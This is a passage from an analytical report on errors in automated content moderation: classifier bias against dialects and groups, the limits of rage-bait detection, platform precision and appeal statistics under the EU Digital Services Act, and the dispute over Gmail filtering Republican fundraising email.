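Toxicity classifiers have flagged some groups of people more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the older evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Part of the problem was in the labels, because people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In 2021, another team found that a widely used toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it took friendly mock insults literally.

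Hartmann and colleagues still found similar problems in 2024 when they tested five commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. All five tended to flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech). They also treated words for groups, such as "black", as evidence of hate. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people in one set, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

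The services also missed hate that used no offensive words. Jigsaw's Perspective missed 75 percent of the hateful statements in a collection of mostly machine-written examples of this kind. Its false positive rate was 3 percent on a collection of long comments and 42 percent on a collection of short posts, so a service's error rate on one collection is weak evidence of how it will perform on others. A platform using such a tool to find rage bait would flag people who respond to abuse and miss provocateurs who stay civil.

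Sabadin and colleagues ran the newest tests, on five freely available systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two recent multilingual LLMs built to screen text. The researchers measured how well each system ranked hateful statements above harmless ones that use similar words, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a vendor that could gain from this finding, but the test cases are public.

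Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if an audit counts only false positives. For example, a system that detects nothing in Arabic flags no Arabic posts, so it has no false positives in that language. Audits also have to measure missed items for each group.

Nobody has published comparable tests for rage bait. Qi and colleagues don't break down their detector's errors by dialect, group or political side. Related models do show similar bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score text to train LLMs, matched human preferences about 4 percent less often on African American Language than on mainstream white English. Rage-bait labels may be even more open to bias than toxicity labels, because the Japanese crowdworkers had to consider whether a post angered them personally,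 and people with different politics would get angry at different posts.

### Whether a classifier can judge intent

Qi and colleagues think a classifier can recognise deliberate provocation well enough to be useful. The two crowdworkers agreed on most posts using only three short criteria, and the flagged posts drew anger. A platform can tolerate a fair number of disputed cases if it only shows such posts to somewhat fewer people.

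Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) give the main reason for doubt in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*. They write that intent "is not a feature of content itself" but a state of mind. They reviewed online abuse classifiers and 42 English datasets used to train them, and concluded that the models typically are not designed to capture intent, although platforms' rules often mention it. They also point out that several people may be involved in one item. The man who washes his steak may want to provoke people, while the cook who shares his video to warn them about food poisoning does not.

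Courts face the same difficulty and infer intent from evidence. Wang and colleagues describe two standards that courts use. The first requires that a person wanted a particular result, and the second only that they knew the result was likely and didn't care. The second would be easier for a classifier to apply to rage bait, since it only has to predict whether readers will be angry. But it would also cover a columnist who publishes her view on abortion because she believes it, knowing it will infuriate half her readers. To exclude her, a platform has to show that a poster wanted the anger for attention or money, and the text rarely contains evidence of that.

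Another option is to drop intent from the definition, as Mordecki and colleagues did when they labelled clickbait. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a study that reordered X users' feeds, had an LLM look for specific signs, which according to The Decoder included support for political violence and attacks on political opponents. People can check the text for such signs and debate whether they are present. The resulting category is worth measuring, but it differs from rage bait because it includes sincere partisan hostility and excludes nonpolitical bait such as the steak example.

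Evidence about an account could reveal more about a poster's intent than any single post. A person who scolds people for not washing steak one week and for washing it the next can't be sincere both times. In the Stanford University interview, Angèle Christin similarly advises looking at what else a poster shares and stands to gain. Platforms have both the posting history and the payment records. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X already uses its LLM, Grok, to remove accounts from its payment scheme if they solicit engagement. X doesn't have to infer a motive, though, because the request for engagement is in the text. None of the studies described here tests a rage-bait classifier that uses an account's history.

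For now, a rage-bait flag is mostly a prediction that a post will make people angry, and it can hurt the person who wrote the post. Qi and colleagues published their prompt, their models and the ID numbers of the training posts, but withheld the labels to protect the posters' reputations. A platform can demote a post based on such a prediction without publicly calling its author a rage baiter.

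## What platforms' own records show

Platforms rarely reveal how a classifier scored a post or what threshold it used. They do publish their rules, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report how many items they acted against, how many people complained and how often a complaint succeeded. These reports cover real use, which tests on labelled data can't, but each company counts its own errors.

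### Rules against bait

Facebook divided engagement bait into five kinds when it launched its detection model in December 2017. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook demotes spammy posts begging for likes and comments* (2017) lists them as vote, reaction, comment, share and tag bait. A vote-bait post assigns a reaction to each choice, such as a heart for cats and a thumbs-up for dogs, so every vote also counts as engagement. Staffordshire University's *Facebook, Engagement Baiting, And What Not To Do* (2018) describes a cricket club whose post asking followers to engage reached over 2,000 people, while its ordinary posts rarely reached 200.

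The model at first covered only English. According to Silverman and Huang, Facebook extended it to 22 more languages by June 2018, to comments that November and to speech in videos in January 2019. They give no error rate for any of these versions. Facebook phased in the harsher penalty for repeat offenders over several weeks so that publishers could change their habits first.

Under later rules, Facebook stops paying accounts that post very long captions, many hashtags or captions unrelated to the picture, and shows their posts only to followers, according to The Verge's *Meta is trying to clean up Facebook spam*. Meta's example of a mismatch is a photograph of a dog captioned with facts about aeroplanes. A program can detect this, but it could also flag a deadpan joke under a picture of a dog. *Meta cracks down on Facebook content fraud* (Akintaro, 2025) reports that Meta acted against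 about 500,000 accounts for spammy behaviour or fake engagement in the first half of 2025.

Under a simpler rule that X announced in July 2026, a creator who makes three requests for engagement loses revenue sharing, and X refers the account to its policy team for suspension. Business Today Kenya's *Changes on X Creator Revenue Sharing Program* reprints the announcement, in which Nikita Bier writes that Grok "now catches all of these" and that X removed nearly 4,000 accounts from the programme that day. Nobody outside X can check whether Grok catches every request, because X can count only the ones it found. Bier doesn't say how many of the removals were mistakes.

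Waiting for a third offence protects honest creators. Suppose a creator writes ten posts that Grok might misread, and Grok has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one. A rule that acted on the first flag would penalise 40 percent of such creators, but a rule that waits for three would penalise about 1 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a creator who ends every post with the same misread phrase could collect three flags in a day.

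YouTube's spam policy forbids titles and thumbnails that deceive viewers about what a video contains, and YouTube can remove videos that break it. Its payment rules cover mass-produced videos, which it has called "inauthentic content" since July 2025. These videos can stay online but can't earn a share of advertising revenue.

### How many removals are wrong

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would loosen its moderation to allow more speech. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It then limited its automatic searches to the most serious violations and began to publish its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct.

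Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision (the share of removals that were correct) of more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram by the middle of 2026, so about one in eleven Facebook removals was still wrong.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in that third quarter. Both figures can be true because Meta removes under 1 percent of all content. If errors fell evenly on everyone, a person who posted three times a day would lose at most about one legitimate post a year. Still, Meta counted 36.5 million false positives on Facebook that quarter, or about 400,000 a day, and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy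 enforcement 'mistakes'*.

By August 2025, Meta had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Part of that reduction probably came from removing less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. A platform that halves its removals at the same precision also halves its mistakes. Precision improved much less, from between 80 and 90 percent to about 91 percent.

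The fall in spam removals is also ambiguous, since Facebook may have left more spam up or spammers may have posted less. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the volume of removals depends both on spammers' tactics and on the company's ability to detect them. The report's measures for spam include the number of items acted on, appealed and restored, but not precision, so the 91 percent can't be assumed to hold for spam.

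Meta also measures itself against rules it wrote. If a reviewer confirms that a removed post broke a rule, the removal counts as correct, even if many users would think the rule too broad. Meta's measurement methods also change. In late 2025 it attributed apparent increases in nudity and bullying largely to changes in how it trained reviewers, which altered the labels on its samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure violations from then on, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

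By June 2026, LLMs had also replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*. In Meta's tests, the LLMs made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that they shouldn't, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be right, since the systems could make fewer mistakes than people on average but more in some languages.

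### Who appeals, and who wins

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025, before LLMs did most of this work. Facebook removed 23.8 million unpaid posts, comments and similar items, of which 10.9 million were spam. Automated systems made 99.4 percent of the spam removals. The shares in the table are calculated from the published counts and are approximate because some complaints concern earlier decisions.

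| What Facebook acted against | Items | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in unpaid posts | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% |
| Spam in adverts and shop listings (includes Instagram) | 240,000 | 12% | 61% |
| Cybersecurity violations | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 920,000 | 21% | 12% |
| Posts that lost payment but stayed up | 890,000 | 5.9% | 36% |

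Businesses appealed against spam decisions more than three times as often as ordinary users did, and their appeals succeeded more than twice as often. Businesses have money at stake, while a user whose comment disappears may not think it worth complaining. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that the removals were right.

Facebook restored about 106,000 spam items after appeals, roughly 1 percent of those it removed. If 10 percent of the spam removals were wrong, which is about Meta's error rate for all removals, Facebook made 1.1 million mistakes and corrected only about one in ten on appeal. Applying the 27 percent success rate of appeals to every removal gives almost 3 million mistakes, but that is probably far too many, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The records aren't enough to tell where the true number lies between 106,000 and 3 million. Even the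 lower figure is uncertain, since Meta points out that not every restoration corrects an error.

To find faulty classifiers, Meta runs a system before launch without acting on the results and has people check them. After launch, it monitors the numbers of removals, appeals and successful appeals, and engineers may investigate if these look abnormal. A fault is less likely to trigger an investigation if the people it affects don't appeal.

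Meta reversed 4.1 percent of automatic decisions on Facebook and Instagram together. For unpaid content on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, with English at 10.7 percent and Italian at 23.1 percent. Every language's rate exceeds the overall rate, so the overall rate must include many decisions that the language table leaves out. Italian speakers may have faced more errors than Slovenian speakers, or they may have complained more.

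Users across all platforms in the EU have appealed against 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52 percent of the decisions in the cases they closed. The people who brought these disputes presumably had unusually strong cases or were unusually persistent.

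Some appeals are never properly reviewed. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube, because YouTube had not sent it the disputed content. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that people Meta banned by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. If the model that reviews an appeal makes the same mistake as the first model, it will reject the appeal, and the published reversal rate will fall even though the errors remain.

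### Two sets of books

The EU requires the largest platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database and to publish summary reports, which have followed a common template since the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight social media platforms. YouTube's summary counts 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules for user content, but the database has 170,000. X's summary counts 20.9 million, and the database has none. Facebook's totals were much closer, with 172 million in the summary and 184 million in the database.

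The records of automation are also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automatic moderation in their summaries, yet neither marked a single decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared.

The summaries must also include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated systems. These are the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025.

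| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, user content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent even though its systems miss nearly half of the violations, because violations are such a small share of all posts. If YouTube's recall figure for user content is right, it misses 9,985 of every 10,000 violations. That is hard to believe, even though Naveed and colleagues found that YouTube was slow to remove misleading thumbnails, and YouTube may have calculated the figure differently from the other platforms. X's 99 percent is also hard to check, because the figures don't show how thoroughly anyone searched the unflagged posts for missed violations.

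None of these figures is specific to bait. A platform could recognise copied spam links very well and engagement bait poorly, and its average would mostly reflect its performance on the links.

### The spam filter that removed coronavirus news

On 17 March 2020, Facebook users found that posts linking to ordinary news articles about the coronavirus had been replaced by notices saying the posts broke the site's spam standards, The Japan Times (2020) reported. One user, Mike Godwin, complained that Facebook had treated a Times of Israel article as spam. Instagram users had the same problem, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

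Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, suspected that an anti-spam rule was "going haywire". Facebook had sent its content moderators home the day before, and most could not work from home because of the company's privacy commitments. Stamos wondered whether this was the start of machine learning running with less human oversight, according to the AI Incident Database (2020).

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, denied any connection. He blamed a bug in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites, and said the system had also removed "a lot of other posts". He wrote that these posts covered every topic, not only the virus, and that Facebook had restored all of them. Some users replied that their posts were still missing, Input noted. Outsiders could not tell whether Rosen's explanation or Stamos's was right, because both fitted what users could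 see.

On Rosen's account, a higher threshold might not have helped, because the posts weren't borderline cases. A system that checks links can mistake a newspaper's address for a scammer's and remove every post with that link at once, however clearly it is written. This kind of fault is easier to notice than scattered errors because thousands of people complain on the same day. It also does more harm if the news is urgent, and restoring a post later doesn't bring back the readers it missed.

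Similar faults still occur. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls a very brief period. Meta's quarterly average for precision smooths out such spikes, so it is of little use to someone who lost a post during one.

### What a wrong decision costs

| Action | Cost to a wrongly accused author | Does the author find out? | Can the author appeal? |
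|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The post's whole audience, and sometimes the account | Usually, from a notice | Yes, and in the EU to an outside body too |
| Demotion | Part of the audience | Often only from a fall in views | In the EU, yes |
| Label | Some readers' trust | Yes, the label is on the post | Depends on the platform |
| Loss of payment | Income, while the post stays up | Yes, when the money stops | Yes, on Facebook and X |

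Demotion is milder than removal, but its mistakes are harder to discover. A writer whose post reaches 300 people instead of 3,000 may conclude that it was dull. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge demotion, but they can use that right only if they know their post was demoted. The Act requires platforms to give authors reasons but exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so someone whom a classifier mistakes for a bulk spammer may never be told.

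Facebook's EU figures count demotions in nine categories, including 9 million for fact-checked misinformation, but none of the categories is clickbait, engagement bait or spam. Under its guidelines, Facebook demotes clickbait links and engagement bait, so it has presumably demoted many such posts in the EU, but nobody outside the company knows how many. The figures it does publish aren't reassuring, since Facebook lifted 56 percent of the demotions for nudity that users appealed against, about the same share as for removals.

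Outside help with demotion is also more limited. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the types of dispute the centre took in the year to March 2026: removed posts, removed Pages and groups, suspended accounts, and content that platforms had left up. The list doesn't include demotion or loss of payment.

Withholding payment suits bait because it removes the reason for posting it without restricting speech. X applied the same idea to AI-generated war videos in March 2026. Creators who don't disclose that such a video is artificial lose revenue sharing for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again, but X still lets people share the videos (404 Media, 2026). A wrongly penalized hobbyist loses a few dollars, while a full-time creator can lose a month's rent, and their audience won't notice and complain as it would about a removed post.

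A label does the least harm when it is correct, since a sponsored post with a notice can still reach everyone. If the label is wrong, every reader sees a false accusation. Facebook's EU report has no figures for labels, so it doesn't show how often authors dispute them.

### Strict filtering or restraint

Scam adverts provide the strongest recent evidence for stricter filtering. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough to stop them on Facebook and Instagram. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), the Commission counts millions of deceptive adverts with billions of impressions in the EU, some using AI-generated videos or images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. Meta rejects the finding. It removed 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92 percent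 of them before anyone reported them and the other 13 million or so only after a report.

Facebook's recall of 52 percent supports the same conclusion, as do complaints from people who report posts. In the first half of 2025, EU users objected 1.9 million times to Facebook leaving something up, and Facebook then removed the item in about 10 percent of cases. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. This is evidence of harm from looser moderation in general, but hate is a different category, and the policy change may not have caused the rise.

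The main evidence for limiting automatic enforcement comes from Meta, which cut it back in 2025. Meta reported far fewer mistakes afterward, while most kinds of violation stayed about as common as before. If that is right, many of the earlier removals achieved little. But Meta made these measurements itself, there were exceptions such as bullying on Facebook, and the published highlights include no figure for spam or bait.

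Errors also tend to occur when speech matters most. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. High activity is a standard sign of a spam bot, but a protest group is also very active on its busiest day. In Brazil's presidential election the same month, both leading campaigns complained of unfair restrictions, and the electoral court ordered Meta to treat them equally.

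The threshold rule helps explain why the two sides can both be right. At a precision of 90 percent, removing everything a platform flags makes sense only if a wrongful removal is less than nine times as bad as leaving a violation up. Most people would accept that condition for adverts that could empty somebody's savings account. Posts begging for likes do so little harm that wrongly removing one honest post could easily be worse than leaving nine of them up, which favours demotion or loss of payment over removal. Human review can also make strict filtering safer where mistakes are serious. Meta's filing to the Brazilian court listed a human check within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

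## Political email and Gmail's spam filter

American campaigns raise much of their money by email. Supporters click a link and give small sums through WinRed, which processes donations to Republicans, or ActBlue, which does the same for Democrats. If the message goes to spam, the supporter will probably never see the link. Republicans have complained for years that Gmail sends far more Republican mail than Democratic mail to spam. The dispute has led to an audit of Gmail's filter, a test with paired emails, data from people who track spam, and estimates of lost donations.

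### The 2020 audit

In an early test of how Gmail sorts political mail as a whole, The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, signed up a new Gmail address with more than 200 political groups and received 5,134 emails in four months. Gmail put 40 percent of them in spam and 50 percent under the "promotions" tab.

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) compared how spam filters treated campaign emails from the two parties. The researchers, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, opened 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They used a program to subscribe the accounts to the campaigns of both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. They left 22 accounts on each service untouched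 so that user actions could not influence the filter.

In the untouched accounts, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican emails to spam and 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. Outlook sent 95.8 percent of Democratic emails to spam and 75.4 percent of Republican ones. Yahoo also filtered more Democratic mail, by about 14 percentage points. WinRed's *GOP unity forces Google to back down* describes the Gmail result as 59 percent more Republican emails in spam, but 59 is the gap in percentage points, and a Republican email was about eight times as likely as a Democratic one to go to spam.

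The researchers also tested whether users' actions changed Gmail's filtering. In some accounts they read every email daily, which made almost no difference. In others they moved either every inbox email to spam or every spam email to the inbox, every five days from mid-September. The table shows the share of each party's emails that Gmail sent to spam.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic emails | Republican emails | Gap in percentage points |
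|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59 |
| User moved inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 30 |
| User moved spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5 |

Gmail therefore adapted to a user who wanted the mail, but Outlook hardly did. Moving Outlook's spam to the inbox lowered the share it filtered by only 5 percentage points for Democratic emails and 8 for Republican ones. WinRed, however, says that Republican staff repeatedly moved their own candidates' emails to the inbox and Gmail kept filtering them. Iqbal and colleagues used only four Gmail accounts for that part of the experiment, so their result and WinRed's claim could both be true, for different accounts or years.

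An opinion piece in The Hill criticized the audit for using few accounts, ignoring Apple's email service and automating the sign-ups. The number of accounts matters little, because the 22 untouched accounts on each service gave similar results. The automated sign-up was the same for both parties, so it is unlikely to have caused the gap. A more serious limitation is that no real person used these accounts. Real supporters open emails, move some out of the spam folder and report others, and the audit found that such actions can shrink the Gmail gap from 59 points to 5. The 59-point gap describes how Gmail treated new subscribers who never touched the spam folder.

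Whether the filtered emails were errors depends on the definition of spam. Under Spamhaus's rule, mail is spam only if it is unsolicited, and the accounts were subscribed to all of it. By that rule, every campaign email in the spam folder was a false positive, and Gmail's false positive rate was 67.6 percent for one party and 8.2 percent for the other. Google's definition, which Iqbal and colleagues quote from a 2007 paper, covers any email the user doesn't want. The accounts had no real users whose preferences could be checked, so the audit can't determine how many emails were wrongly filtered under Google's definition, though it can still compare how often each party's emails were filtered.

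### What the matched emails leave out

Republican and Democratic emails might differ in ways that have nothing to do with party. Iqbal and colleagues tried to allow for this with propensity score matching. They used an email's features to estimate the probability that it came from a Republican, then paired Republican and Democratic emails with nearly the same probability and dropped those with no close match. One comparison used ten surface features, including length, readability, capital letters and the number of links and images. Six others used the vocabulary of particular topics, such as fundraising or voter mobilisation.

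The gap between the shares of Republican and Democratic emails that Gmail sent to spam stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison. It shrank most, by 16 to 17 points, for emails about campaigns and political issues, because Gmail sent almost all Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina or the "radical left" to spam, and few Democratic emails used those terms. The measured differences in wording and layout therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

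Matching can't account for features that the researchers didn't measure, and the most important of these is the sender's reputation. Gmail's filter uses the sending domain and how often recipients complain about it, but the audit had no data on complaints. Iqbal and colleagues considered only the server that sent each email, and set it aside because large marketing firms handled over 80 percent of each party's mail. But the mix of firms differed by party. Both used Amazon's email service and Mailgun, while Republicans also relied on BlueHornet and Acoustic, and Democrats on Blue State Digital and NGP VAN.

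Iqbal and colleagues write that the sender's political affiliation "appears to play some role". The matched emails support a weaker conclusion, that something associated with affiliation plays a role. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that the filters learned from voters who marked certain campaigns as spam. They also say they have no reason to believe the services created the gaps deliberately.

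### Equal rules and equal outcomes

A filter can apply the same evidence, weights and threshold to every sender and still let a larger share of one party's mail into the inbox. A Google spokesperson told Fox News, a conservative network, that political affiliation has "absolutely no bearing" on how Gmail classifies mail, and that the classifications adjust to what users do. The audit can't refute this claim about the filter's rules because it measured outcomes.

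A spam filter that applies the same rules to both parties will flag their emails at the same rate only if recipients want them equally. Suppose each party sends 1,000 emails, and recipients don't want 200 of the Democratic ones and 500 of the Republican ones. If the filter catches 80 percent of unwanted mail and wrongly flags 2 percent of wanted mail for both parties, it sends 176 Democratic and 410 Republican emails to spam. A wanted email still has the same 2 percent chance of being flagged, whichever party sent it.

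Differences in how much of the mail was unwanted can't easily explain a gap as large as Gmail's, though. With the same error rates, 84 percent of Republican emails and 8 percent of Democratic ones would have had to be unwanted. A limit on complaints is a more plausible explanation, because it can turn a small difference between senders into a large difference in delivery.

A spam filter with no information about party could still favour one. As a hypothetical example, suppose two committees send the same number of emails to the same list, and 60 percent of the people on it lean Democratic. People report 0.5 percent of emails from the party they oppose and 0.05 percent from the party they support. The Republican committee's complaint rate is then 0.32 percent and the Democratic committee's is 0.23 percent. A filter that sent all mail from any sender with a complaint rate above 0.30 percent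 to spam would block all the Republican mail and none of the Democratic mail, though the two committees had behaved identically. Whether to call that bias depends on whether recipients' dislike of a party is a fair reason to filter its mail. It plainly is when it affects only the mail of the person who dislikes the party, but it is harder to defend when it decides what reaches somebody else.

Outlook and Yahoo showed the opposite pattern to Gmail, filtering more Democratic than Republican mail. If Republican mail had simply been spammier in 2020, all three services should have filtered more of it, so the cause must lie partly in something that differs between them, such as how their filters weigh evidence or how their users react. For example, the same rules could produce both patterns if Gmail's users complained more about Republican mail and Yahoo's users more about Democratic mail. Only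 the companies can check this, because they hold the complaint records.

### Two emails with different donation links

In the summer of 2025 the dispute shifted from whole campaigns to donation links. On 13 August the New York Post reported on a memo from Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republican candidates and committees, which said that Gmail was flagging emails with WinRed links. According to Townhall, a conservative outlet, the firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link, and Gmail put a warning on the WinRed version and sent it to spam, while the ActBlue version went to the inbox. The firm said that other Republican vendors and personal accounts had the same problem.

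The firm's own video seems to show something milder. According to a blog post by mario-voux (2025), each email in the video linked to WinRed or ActBlue only indirectly, through a Google Doc. The WinRed email carried a banner calling it dangerous, but both emails reached the inbox. If that description is right, Gmail either followed the link into the document or reacted to another difference between the messages, such as the words "WR Hyperlink Test".

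A paired test can show whether a link matters better than an audit can, because it holds the text and sender constant. The test needs to be repeated, since a filter can treat two copies of one message differently for reasons unrelated to the link. Even a perfect paired test would show only that Gmail treated the WinRed link worse, not whether party was the reason. To test that, the firm could have sent the same Republican appeal with a link to a donation site that had a clean record. If that email had arrived without a warning, WinRed's reputation would be the likelier explanation. The firm could also have put a link with a poor reputation into a Democratic appeal to see whether Gmail added the same warning.

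### What the spam traps recorded

People who track spam offered an explanation based on WinRed's reputation. Krebs (2025), a computer security journalist, interviewed operators of two services that use spam traps, which are addresses set up only to catch unsolicited mail. Nobody uses a trap address to subscribe, so a sender who reaches one has probably collected addresses from websites or bought a list. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company, caught nearly four times as many WinRed emails as ActBlue emails in its traps in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, said his traps showed the same pattern, which he attributed to how the mail was sent rather than its content.

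The spam-trap hits are direct evidence about consent, which neither the audit nor the paired test measured. But the fourfold figure is a count of hits over one week. If Republican campaigns had sent four times as much mail from equally clean lists, the count would look the same. Comparing the two platforms' practices would require dividing hits by emails sent. Later reports treated the count as a rate. Buzzetti, in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, a conservative opinion piece, writes that WinRed mail hit traps at four times the "rate".

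The traps also don't show what Gmail did with the information. A blocklist entry affects Gmail's users only if Gmail consults the list or receives similar evidence itself. WinRed says Google told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission that it would stop using third-party blocklists, which suggests that Google had been using them. If so, the warnings on WinRed links could have come from a rule that used SURBL's data and applied to every sender, regardless of party.

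That explanation raises a different fairness problem, because WinRed serves many Republican campaigns and a poor reputation for its links affects all of them, including campaigns that mail only their own subscribers. Small organisations that share an IP address with a spammer have the same problem. Townhall's report on the Republican project Inbox.GOP reproduces a March 2026 post calling for email platforms to "white-label" links, which would give each client links under its own name instead of a shared one. Each campaign would then build its own reputation.

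Some Republican fundraisers accept part of the criticism. *They Not Like US*, by itsthedoomscroll, collects reader comments, including one from a person in the industry who says that there is bias but calls it a "lazy excuse". The commenter blames aggressive tactics and says that quite a few vendors have no trouble reaching the inbox. The comments are few and unrepresentative, but they go against the writers' own interest. They also suggest comparing vendors across parties. If careful Republican vendors reach the inbox as often as Democratic ones, sending practices matter more than party.

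Aggressive wording is common on both sides, so it can't explain much of the gap by itself. *Hook and squeeze*, by the political scientist Adam Bonica (writing as data4democracy), quotes Democratic emails that beg, claim that all hope is lost or announce a quadruple match that expires in 180 minutes. Such messages resemble the clickbait and engagement bait that social platforms demote.

### How much money the filter cost

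Republican committees earlier estimated that Gmail's filter had cost them $2 billion. According to Fox News, they based this on the $737 million that conservative candidates raised from Gmail users through WinRed in 2019 and 2020, and on the audit's finding that only 32 percent of those candidates' emails reached the inbox. If the missing emails had raised money at the same rate, full delivery would have brought in about $2.3 billion over those two years, roughly $1.6 billion more than the candidates received.

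That reasoning applies a figure from untouched accounts to people who gave money. Donors had presumably opened at least one campaign's mail, and some had probably moved messages out of the spam folder. In the audit, Gmail filtered very little after messages were moved this way. Donors' inboxes therefore probably received far more than 32 percent of the mail. People who never looked at the mail would probably have given less even if all of it had arrived. The $2 billion is a poor estimate of the loss, even if the audit's percentages are exact.

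Buzzetti's headline gives a figure of 142,000 lost donations. This is a more modest kind of claim because it counts gifts instead of assuming that every email is worth the same. Any such count still depends on how many donations would have arrived under a different filter, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is a natural experiment, in which a sudden change affects some donors but not similar ones.

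Suppose Gmail starts putting warnings on WinRed links one week, while other email services change nothing. The table gives invented weekly counts of first-time donors.

| Donors | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinRed, Gmail users | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| WinRed, users of other services | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| ActBlue, Gmail users | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| ActBlue, users of other services | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |

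WinRed lost 400 donors a week among Gmail users. It also lost 100 a week among people who use other services, perhaps because they were tired of appeals, so the estimated drop specific to Gmail would be 300 a week. ActBlue's figures fell equally on all services, which suggests that Gmail users in general had not become less generous.

The calculation assumes that giving by Republican donors on Gmail and elsewhere would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption would be wrong if campaigns had changed how they wrote to Gmail users in the same week. Some donors may also have given later, or in response to a text message, so a campaign that missed a first donation didn't necessarily lose the money.

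Even a perfect estimate of the donations lost to filtering would not show whether the filtering was fair. If WinRed's clients had started mailing people who never subscribed, the filter would have been right to block those emails despite the lost donations. Some donations are also of doubtful benefit to the donors. Bonica combined federal records of more than 300 million donations with ages from voter registration lists, and found that the donors who respond to Democratic mass appeals are overwhelmingly elderly. A small group of them gives most of the money. A filter that stopped such appeals would reduce donations but leave some of those donors better off.

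### The complaints and the lawsuit

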